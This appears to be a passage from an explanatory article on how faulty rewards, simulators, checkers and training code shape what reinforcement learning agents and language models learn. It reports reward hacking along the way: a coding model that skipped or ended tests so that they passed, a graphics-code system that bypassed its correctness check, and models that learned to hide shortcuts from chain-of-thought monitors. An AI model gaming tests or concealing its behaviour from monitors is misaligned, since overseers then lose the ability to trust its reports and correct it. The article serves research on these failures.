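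*Clipping* replaces any reward beyond a limit with the limit itself, which can change the order of policies even when the objective has only one term. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agents used one algorithm with the same settings for dozens of games whose scores differ enormously in size, so the researchers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that this did no harm in Pong, where rewards never exceed these limits. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, it made the agent maximize how often it scored instead of how many points it earned. A pellet worth 25 points and a ghost worth 1,600 both became +1, so eating four pellets counted four times as much as eating the ghost, although it earned a sixteenth of the points.

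Van Hasselt and colleagues removed the clipping, left the rewards unchanged, and rescaled the values that the network had to predict. Each time they adjusted this scale during training, they also adjusted the network's last layer so that its existing predictions stayed the same. In Ms. Pac-Man, the new agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

Restoring the real scores didn't help in every game. The new agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of 57 games, and the median difference was only 0.4%. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the new agent's lower score partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents consider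 only the next dozen or so seconds. Clipping happened to compensate for this short horizon in Time Pilot, so removing it exposed the problem.

Rachum and colleagues also plan to use clipping as an error in Treasure Grid. Clipping would make large and small treasures equally valuable, at +1, and reduce the penalty for a pit from −5 to −1. A route through a pit to a large treasure would then count as 0 instead of its true value of 5, so the agent should prefer any small treasure it can reach safely.

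### How common are these errors?

Nobody has measured how often such errors occur across reinforcement learning projects, but researchers have found them in some of the most widely used software. For years, OpenAI Gym, the standard interface between agents and environments, did not clearly separate true endings from cut-offs. Its successor, Gymnasium, reports them as separate signals (*Gymnasium*, 2024). Another library, Gymnax, has done so only since version 1.0 (*Jaxnasium*, 2026).

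The update can go wrong even with separate signals. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on training legged robots, notes that simulators by default return the state after a reset instead of the one just before it. Code that correctly bootstraps at a time limit may therefore use the value of the next episode's first state, which is unrelated to the robot's state when time ran out.

*Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) describes faults that produced no error message. The library RLlib gave some agents a final reward of 0 instead of the one they had earned. A version of Tianshou dropped rewards that an agent earned during its opponent's turn. SuperSuit overwrote information about the final state, and one program for StarCraft battles trained on the empty steps after a unit's death as if they were real. In one mode, Gymnasium 1.3 omitted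 the first reward of most episodes from its statistics, which made the reported scores wrong but didn't affect training.

Gou and Lu also introduced faults deliberately, including labelling every time limit as a true ending in three training runs on Pendulum, a simple balancing task. All three runs passed two checks of their learning curves, one for sufficient improvement and one for similarity to ten normal runs. Most of the faults they tried did little damage. Of 728 faulty runs that passed both checks on four simulated tasks, 723 produced policies that scored within or above the normal range. But these tasks give frequent rewards, and Gou and Lu caution that the result may not hold where rewards are rare or tasks are long.

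Different time limits can also distort comparisons between programs. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares five popular versions of the same algorithm on 56 Atari games. Three versions beat a professional human player in half of their runs, while the other two did so in fewer than 15%. Even the better three differed significantly in nine games. One of them allowed longer episodes than the others, and giving it the same limit of 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play, removed the difference in three of those games. Its average score in Atlantis fell from 2.09 million to 0.85 million, perhaps partly because shorter games leave less time to score. Two differences in how the programs computed their updates had no significant effect, and the differences in the other six games remained unexplained.

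Language models have a time limit too, which is the maximum response length. *What Broke & Why* describes a first attempt to train a model on arithmetic puzzles with a limit of 256 tokens. Every response reached the limit before it was complete, so the checker failed them all and the model had nothing to learn from. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of responses were cut off, and the average reward rose to 2.96 out of about 3. The first problem was easy to notice because nothing worked. A limit that cut off only the longest responses would be harder to notice because the model could still learn, but it would learn to prefer short answers even when a longer one was more likely to be right.

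## What happens when the objective is right but the simulator or checker is faulty?

A reward function can express the designers' goal exactly and still reward the wrong thing. The computed reward depends on the environment, often a simulation, and on a check that decides whether the agent succeeded. If the simulation allows something that should be impossible, or the check counts a failure as a success, training favours policies that benefit from the mistake.

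### Simulated worlds with false assumptions

In 2020, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground, with walls, boxes and ramps that the agents could move and lock in place. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them, which was what the researchers wanted. But Dharna and colleagues recount that the first playground had no edges, and the hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it forever. The researchers had assumed that the game would stay in one place. They then enclosed the area and penalized agents for leaving it.

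The agents then found errors in the simulated physics. Seekers moved a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. Hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that forced them through the wall. The designers had assumed that agents need something to push against and that solid objects can't pass through each other, but these rules hold in a simulator only if someone programs them correctly. The designers could fix the errors directly by removing an agent's pushing force when it is off the ground and making contact between objects stiffer. In the published experiment, the hiders learned to stop seekers from riding boxes by locking the boxes in place first.

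The StarCraft project in which agents farmed regenerating shields also had a simulator fault. When the researchers trained agents without shaping rewards, the reward kept rising, so they thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched some battles, they saw that the agents were running out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, was taking over their units. The researchers had assumed that the learned policies would control the units throughout each battle. They changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over. A penalty for leaving the area might also have worked, but it would have changed a correct reward to make up for a faulty simulator.

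Some simulators are themselves trained networks. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one network to compress the images of the video game Doom and another to predict what would happen next, then trained a small controller entirely inside these predictions. The controller had to survive monsters that shoot fireballs. It learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The false assumption was that the predictions would stay accurate for movements unlike those in the training data. The controller could also read the predicting network's internal state, which no player of the real game can see, and this made the errors easier to find. To fix this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the predictions more random, so that tricks that depended on a particular error no longer worked reliably.

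Training in the real world avoids simulator errors, but the check can still be wrong. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to configure a physical circuit to produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by picking up and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Its output fluctuated rapidly, but it looked steady enough because the scoring program measured only two milliseconds of it, or 50 cycles of the intended signal.

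### People who judge by appearances

People can often recognize success that nobody knows how to define in code, but they can judge only what they see. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The videos showed the scene from one angle, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand appeared to be holding it. The agent needed no concept of deception, because trial and error was enough to find a position that people rated highly. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

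Raters can also have all the information they need but not use it. In the project that produced the sign-reversal accident, Ziegler and colleagues used raters' choices to train GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. The trained models copied most of their sentences whole from the original text, 71% in summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in summaries of news articles.

Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries from the models that copied to be accurate, compared with 6 of 30 on each dataset for the original GPT-2. Models that had first learned from human-written summaries copied far less, but only 11 of their 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of their 30 news summaries were accurate, because they often mixed up names or combined sentences wrongly. The raters had instructions to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy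 but none about copying, so a model that copied did well by those instructions.

But accuracy doesn't explain all of the raters' choices. They preferred the trained models' summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news. They also preferred the first three sentences of the text to human-written summaries, in 97% and 89% of comparisons respectively, and slightly preferred those three sentences to the trained models' summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters mainly checked whether a summary was copied, since this is a quick way to confirm that it is accurate. Ratings kept arriving during training, which made their quality hard to check, and the researchers didn't notice the habit. They planned to collect future ratings in batches so they could check each batch before training on it.

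### Tests and scoring scripts

Programs are faster and more consistent than human raters, but they can also reward an agent that only appears to have succeeded. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play the video game Minecraft and rewarded it when certain items appeared in the player's inventory. Because of a glitch, the agent could make an item appear there without crafting it or using up any materials. It collected the reward but couldn't use the item, so it never learned to make the tools that came next. Another version of the agent, trained beforehand on the first few minutes of human games, already knew how to craft basic items and avoided this problem.

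Software tests have similar gaps. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a reasoning model it was training on programming tasks had learned to pass the tests without solving the tasks. Sometimes the model's code ended the test program early in a way that counted as success, and sometimes it made the program skip the tests. Tricks like these can earn reward on any task that uses the same test software.

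The AI company Sakana AI had a similar problem in February 2025 with a system that rewrote small programs for graphics chips. It reported that many of them ran 10 to 100 times faster than before, but outside programmers soon found that one of the most impressive examples was slower than the original. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in some cases let a program avoid the check that its results were correct. The company tightened the evaluation and said it would revise its paper. The goal was sound and the speed measurement may have been accurate, but the faulty check meant that a program could run faster by skipping the work it was supposed to do.

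Developers also use language models as checkers. Pourcel and colleagues (2024) had one model write programming puzzles that required particular skills and a second model label the skills each puzzle needed. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments that listed impressive skills, regardless of what the code did, and the second model copied the list into its labels. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the second model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites another case, in which model judges approved an answer consisting only of a colon.

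### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof assistant is a much stricter checker, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. The one AI researchers use most is Lean. The research organization Epoch AI requires formal proofs in its benchmark of open problems because programs that check other kinds of answers accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. However, Lean verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to translate the original theorem into that statement, and the translation may be wrong.

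Subtraction is a common source of errors. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0. The rule (a − b) + b = a fails when a is 2 and b is 3, because the left side is 0 + 3 = 3. Lean also defines division by zero as 0. A mathematician who writes a formula in the usual way can produce a statement that looks right but is false, or one that is much easier to prove than the original.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings, including 398 mechanically confirmed defects, such as false theorems and theorems whose assumptions contradict each other. Some warnings are false alarms and many problems appear in several variants, so the total is not an error rate. Contradictory assumptions are especially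 harmful in a training task, because anything can be proved from a contradiction and a short proof earns full reward. Other statements left out part of the problem, such as one that included the inequality to be proved but not the question of when its two sides are equal.

Even careful experts make such mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 recent papers into Lean by hand, and reviewed every statement. An audit by AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In 7 other cases, it found that the published paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team fixed all of these before releasing the statements.

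*Formal Conjectures*, a Google DeepMind project, collects Lean statements of open and solved problems. In their paper on the project, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) report 291 corrected misstatements. Browning and colleagues report 511 merged corrections by 2 October 2026. The project also runs automatic provers on its statements to look for proofs and disproofs, and these runs mostly reveal misstatements.

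A correct proof can leave the intended question open. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a statement of Erdős Problem 124 from this collection. The Lean version contained an unintended assumption, but the proof didn't use it. The more important issue was that Erdős had asked the question in two versions, and Aristotle had proved the easier one. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, pointed this out in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion begun by Nguyễn. The proof seemed to have no bearing on the harder version, which was the one in the original paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version both times and made a mistake in writing it down.

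A developer can reduce this risk by using a statement that other people wrote before the proof existed, because they could not have written it to suit the proof. When OpenAI announced its 2026 proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under an outside force, it used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical changes.

The proof assistant itself can be faulty. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20 that made some unfinished proofs appear complete. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated another bug with a bogus proof of a few lines that Lean displayed as checked. Lean's developers have fixed both bugs. Such bugs are much rarer than misstated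 theorems, but one could affect every task in a training run.

Programmers face the translation problem when they ask a model to write the specification as well as the program. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that a program meets its specification. Suppose a program returns the largest number in a list. The specification "the result is at least as large as every number in the list" passes the verifier, but it also allows a result of 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. A specification that requires nothing passes too. Rewarding a model only for passing therefore doesn't favor more precise specifications.

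Huang and colleagues added a second test. They ran each program to get its real output, altered that output to create wrong results, and rewarded specifications for rejecting them. In their example with four wrong results, the weak specification rejects one and earns 0.25. A stronger one, which also requires the result to be in the list, rejects three and earns 0.75. Compared with imitating examples, training with this reward produced specifications that passed the verifier more often and rejected more wrong results.

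### How often are the checks wrong?

Whether a checker tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends on what it compares. Programs that compare a final answer with a known one err mostly by rejecting correct answers, for instance because the model wrote 0.5 and the answer key has 1/2. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that such programs passed were right, but the programs failed 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they failed 42% to 65% of correct answers. Another study tested answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently. The checking software accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on its settings. One set-up also accepted wrong answers that were off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more.

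Software tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, since a few tests can't cover everything a program might do. Rajan (2026) audited SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, two sets of tasks that ask a model to repair real software. In 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench tasks and at least 25% of those from R2E-Gym, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed every test. With a single attempt per task, the SWE-bench figure was 18.4%. These percentages measure how many tasks can be passed with a wrong repair, which is different from how often wrong repairs pass. A model that isn't looking for gaps in the tests would find fewer of them. When language models wrote new tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct repair.

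The answer key may also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which marks individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. In a sample of database-query tasks, 62% had annotation errors. These figures come from studies with different standards, so they can't be combined into one error rate for training data.

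A checker's error rate also changes as the model it checks improves. In one study, a model judge with no answer key rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones, whose mistakes were more convincing. That experiment didn't involve training, but it suggests that a developer who measures a judge only at the start of training may overestimate how well it will work at the end.

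### What false passes and false failures do to learning

Let ρ⁺ be the chance that a checker passes a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the chance that it fails a right one. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, right answers earn 1 − ρ⁻ on average and wrong ones earn ρ⁺. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A perfect checker has a J of 1. Common training methods for language models compare each response with the average of several responses to the same prompt, so if errors are random, this difference determines how strongly training favours right answers. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for three checkers, which give these values of J:

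| Checker | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, on competition mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, on the same problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Mathematics reward model, on a separate test set | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

If J is positive, random errors should slow learning without changing its direction. At 0 the model learns nothing, and below 0 the checker acts like a reward with the wrong sign. Some results come close to this prediction. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But a different model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so J alone doesn't determine the result. False passes also seem to do more harm than false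 failures at the same J. With J at 0.3, models trained on programming tasks scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false failures, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Errors with a pattern can be much worse, because a model can learn to produce whatever triggers them. In an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues (2026), a checker wrongly passed answers containing the word "python". The model trained with it answered correctly only 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a correct checker. When the checker instead wrongly passed answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because it offered too little advantage over answering correctly. With a real model as the judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers that the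 judge accepted.

False failures withhold reward for correct answers, so a model learns less from its successes. In one study, correcting them raised a model's final average score from 51.8 to 54.5. False failures can also change behaviour in odd ways, as when a model learned to answer in Chinese when a checker rejected correct answers written in English.

False passes do not always lead to a collapse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models on 250 programming tasks, rewarding one group for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a different set of about 105 per task. The training was otherwise the same. After 400 steps, the weaker tests had inflated the main model's reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new tasks scored with the larger set, the two groups differed by only 0.2 points. About half of the rewarded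 answers that failed the larger set were wrong, and the rest were acceptable programs that the larger set had rejected.

The share of false passes didn't grow during training. The models had made the same mistakes before training, which suggests that they weren't learning to exploit the tests. This may be why the damage was so limited. A wrong program that happens to pass one task's tests is of little use on the next task, whereas a keyword or a way of skipping tests works on all of them. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained only briefly, so larger models or longer training could produce a different result.

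A developer can't tell these cases apart by watching the reward, which rises in both. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that this kind of training does not, in general, provide enough information to detect which accepted answers are wrong, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct ones. They propose independently auditing some of the answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased the number of correct responses.

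## Which implementation errors occur in training language models?

Software turns the judgment of a response into a change to the language model in several steps. It assembles the text that the reward model scores, combines the score with other rewards and penalties, and converts the total into an adjustment of the language model's weights. A mistake in any of these steps changes what the model learns, even if the developers chose a good goal and a good way to judge responses. The reversed sign in GPT-2's training was obvious to anyone who read the output. Most of the errors below were harder to notice because the models kept producing plausible text.

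### A reward model that never saw the story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In one task, the model received a long story and a question about it, then chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Trained models became better at persuading human evaluators, who had only a few minutes per question, but no more accurate. The paper presented this as the result of a standard training pipeline.

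A later code review found that the pipeline was far from standard. The reward model should have judged each argument against the story, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code gave the model only the question, the two answers and the argument. If the question were who stole a ring, an argument blaming the butler would get the same score whether the thief in the story was the butler or the cook. The reward could therefore depend on how plausible an argument sounded but not on whether it was true.

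The model in training, Llama 2, also lacked information. It could read 4,096 tokens, but the code cut its input off at 482. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model could do little better than guess an answer and then defend it. When the reviewers reran the training, their models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. The original team had not known that their model already answered B in 88.5% of cases before reward training began.

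The reviewers then corrected one of the experiments. They gave the full story to both models, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

The missing text seems to be only part of the reason for the reward hacking, although Chandna and colleagues conclude that it was entirely responsible. In another run, they cut the texts again but kept the newer model and revised instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the hacking also depended on the older model, the original instructions, or both.

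The review also did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and it reran only one of the paper's three set-ups. In a separate programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. This may have favoured dense programs that people find hard to check, though the reviewers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on that task.

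Wen's team disputes that the missing story was a bug. They say they withheld it to imitate people who have no time to read a long text, and that popular training software often truncates inputs. They also stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, saying they never instructed the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Their reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the review on the forum LessWrong.

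Whether something was a mistake usually depends on what its designers intended, and they say the reward model worked as planned. But the paper did not mention the missing text, and its readers assumed the experiment used ordinary training. The reviewers add that human judges in the earlier study that the experiment imitated also lacked the full story but had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. Whether or not the omission was a mistake, the experiment shows what can happen when the reward carries no information about the truth, which is a much narrower finding than the paper's title suggests.

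### Dividing by the length of the answer

An error can also occur after the reward model or checker has scored the responses correctly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a DeepSeek method that many developers use to train reasoning models, takes a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It then makes the tokens in above-average responses more likely and those in below-average responses less likely.

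To maximize average reward, the update should apply the full difference between a response's reward and its group's average to every token of the response. The original version of GRPO first divides this difference by the number of tokens in the response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this biases training to discourage long wrong answers less than short ones. A penalty of −1 becomes −0.01 per token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.001 per token in one of 1,000.

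The division in effect replaces the reward with a different one. If r is the reward, b the group's average and L the length of the response, the update raises the average of (r − b)/L instead of the average of r. Suppose half of the answers in a group are right, so b is 0.5:

| Answer | Intended weight on each token | Actual weight on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.5 | +0.005 |
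| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.5 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.5 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.5 | −0.0005 |

The altered reward can change the ranking of policies, although it still ranks every right answer above every wrong one. One policy is right 60% of the time, with 1,000 tokens in each right answer and 100 in each wrong one. Another is right 50% of the time and always writes 1,000 tokens. With b held at 0.5, the more accurate policy averages 0.6·0.0005 − 0.4·0.005 = −0.0017, while the less accurate one averages 0. The altered reward is therefore hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, even though the checker made no mistakes.

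The bias rewards shorter responses when the model is right and longer ones when it is wrong. On problems that the model often fails, the easiest way to reduce the penalty may be to write more. This affects both the cost of running a model and the interpretation of experiments. When DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero, the responses grew much longer, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues' result means that the division can cause part of such growth, especially in wrong answers.

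They correct this by dividing by the same constant for every response, which changes only the size of the updates. They also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight responses, this deviation is 0.33 with one right answer and 0.5 with four, so dividing by it scales up the harder prompt's updates about 1.5 times as much as the balanced prompt's. A developer might want this weighting, but it is a choice about which problems matter and doesn't follow from the goal of answering as many as possible correctly.

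In GRPO, the division by length was part of the published formula, so code that included it followed the method correctly. Liu and colleagues found the same division in many open-source programs for an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), whose formula doesn't contain it. A programmer can introduce it by calling a function that averages over tokens where the formula requires a sum.

### A KL penalty with the wrong gradient

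Software can compute the size of the KL penalty correctly and still fail to apply it. With π again the model in training and π_ref the original, the divergence is

KL(π, π_ref) = average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y written by π.

To estimate the divergence, the software has the model write some responses and averages this logarithm over them. Training also needs the *gradient*, which describes how the divergence responds to a small change in each of the model's weights. Such a change affects the divergence by altering both the logarithm for each response and how often the model writes that response.

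Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a Few Pitfalls in KL Divergence Gradient Estimation for RL*, found that a number of open-source projects and papers get this step wrong. The code treats the sampled responses as fixed and differentiates the estimate directly, so it misses the change in how often the model writes them. Since π_ref doesn't depend on the weights being trained, the gradient of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is just the gradient of log π(y). Its average over the model's responses is

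Σ π(y)·∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The first step holds because the gradient of log π(y) is ∇π(y)/π(y). The last holds because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, whatever the weights are. On average, therefore, the penalty has no effect on training. The original model no longer appears in the calculation, so nothing pulls the new model back towards it.

Suppose the original model gives answers A and B equally often, and the new one gives A with probability p = 0.8. The divergence is 0.193, and raising p further increases it at a rate of log 4, or 1.39. The faulty code instead averages the derivatives of log p and log(1 − p), which are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and −1/0.2 = −5. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, they average 0.8·1.25 − 0.2·5 = 0, so the penalty has no average effect on p. The logged divergence of 0.193 is still correct, so a developer watching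 it sees no sign of the error. If the divergence climbs and the developer raises the penalty's weight β, this only adds random variation to the updates.

The usual remedy is to put the logarithm into the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did with GPT-2. The software then treats the logarithm as a constant for each response and multiplies it by the gradient of log π(y). In the example, the average becomes 0.8·0.470·1.25 + 0.2·(−0.916)·(−5), which is the correct value, 1.39.

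Other estimates fail in a different way. GRPO's standard formula for the penalty on a response is

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

which is never negative and has the right average. But differentiating it directly produces, on average, the gradient of KL(π_ref, π), the divergence with the two models swapped. That version mainly charges the new model for giving up responses that the original would write, and it charges very little for new ones that the original would not. Take a model that writes its usual responses half of the time and, the other half, a string of gibberish that the original would produce once in 10^100 responses. The intended divergence is about 114, but the swapped one is only 0.69. The restraint is weakest against the kind of output that the penalty should prevent.

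Tang and Munos describe another omission, specific to sequences. Some programs add up the penalty token by token but ignore how each token affects the text that follows. An early word can lead the model into passages where it drifts much further, so the gradient these programs compute accounts for only part of the penalty.

The harm from these errors depends on the type of reward. Some teams leave out the KL penalty when they use an automatic checker, so a penalty that does nothing could easily go unnoticed there. The risk is greater with a learned reward model, as GPT-2's repetitive output without a penalty showed. The error can also spoil comparisons, because a researcher who switches a faulty penalty on and off may conclude that KL penalties make no difference without having tested a working one.

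### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer. Developers often have a second model read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the reasoning shows the misbehaviour, so some developers try to exclude the reasoning from the inputs used to calculate the reward.

In October 2026, Google described an implementation error in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning, when it should have depended on the work the model handed in. The model could therefore reduce the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them.

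Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, minus 2 if the grader detects it, and honest work earns 0.5 on average. If the grader detects 90% of the shortcuts that the model mentions in its reasoning and 20% of the others, a mentioned shortcut earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 on average and an unmentioned one earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Training therefore favours unmentioned shortcuts, because only they score higher than honest work.

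Google's measurements, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), fit this pattern. During training, the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

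The 61% fall mostly reflects the model using fewer of the telling words, rather than mentioning fewer hacks. If the 26% rise is a fair measure of how many hacks there were, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. Hacks the reasoning mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who counted the telling words would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

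This small run did not contribute to any released model, but other companies have found similar errors in the training of models they did release. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the models it used as graders could read the reasoning of the models they were scoring. It discovered this after building an automatic detector for such exposure and scanning its earlier training runs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a draft of the disclosure before publication. Its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of their reinforcement learning episodes.

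OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and results stayed steady throughout the affected training on a test of how well a monitor can use the models' reasoning. OpenAI also repeated the training without the error for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no difference on that test.

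Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is about effects too small for these tests to detect. Suppose a model mentioned a harmful goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those attempts. That would be about 15 attempts in every million, but training on this scale might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The test scores would stay the same, and the developers would lose evidence that something was wrong. The reviewer put the chance of this at around 3%, and noted that several of OpenAI's supporting claims rest on unpublished evidence.

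The different results at Google and OpenAI are compatible. Google penalized shortcuts, which the model openly discussed in its reasoning, so the penalty was directly relevant to what the model wrote there. The reasoning seems to have had little effect on the scores from OpenAI's graders, which covered only a small part of the training.

Outsiders are unlikely to detect such errors. Redwood Research's earlier post on Anthropic's mistakes, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. The post also notes that Anthropic's case that its models were safe did not rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting it had not been a top priority there.

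### Reasoning can mislead without any penalty on it

Keeping the reward away from the reasoning may not be enough. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models with rewards that depended only on the final output. For each of three tasks, they compared a reward that matched the instructions with one that contradicted them:

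| Task | Instruction | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Exceed the limit |
| Judging | Score two responses that people liked equally | Favour the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude |
| Programming | Write a correct solution | Pass some of the tests but fail at least one |

By the end of training, models with the faulty rewards hacked in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the writing task, a model could plan at length how to stay within the word limit and then write three times that many words. In some programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which gave the monitor nothing to examine.

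Yan and Hewitt suggest that a model's reasoning follows the prompt while its output follows the reward. The prompt and the reward need not directly contradict each other. When they removed the word limit from the prompt, the hacks became harder to detect in two of the three models. The third model listed more topics to cover in its reasoning, so the monitor could guess that the response would be long. A more capable monitor helped only a little, and not at all on the judging task, because the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

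The researchers did find a way to make the reasoning more informative. Another language model examined responses and their scores from the first training run and described what the reward seemed to favour. The researchers then trained a new model with this description added to half of its attempts. The monitor caught 85% of hacks, up from 18%. On the judging task, however, it also raised more false alarms about models trained with the correct reward.

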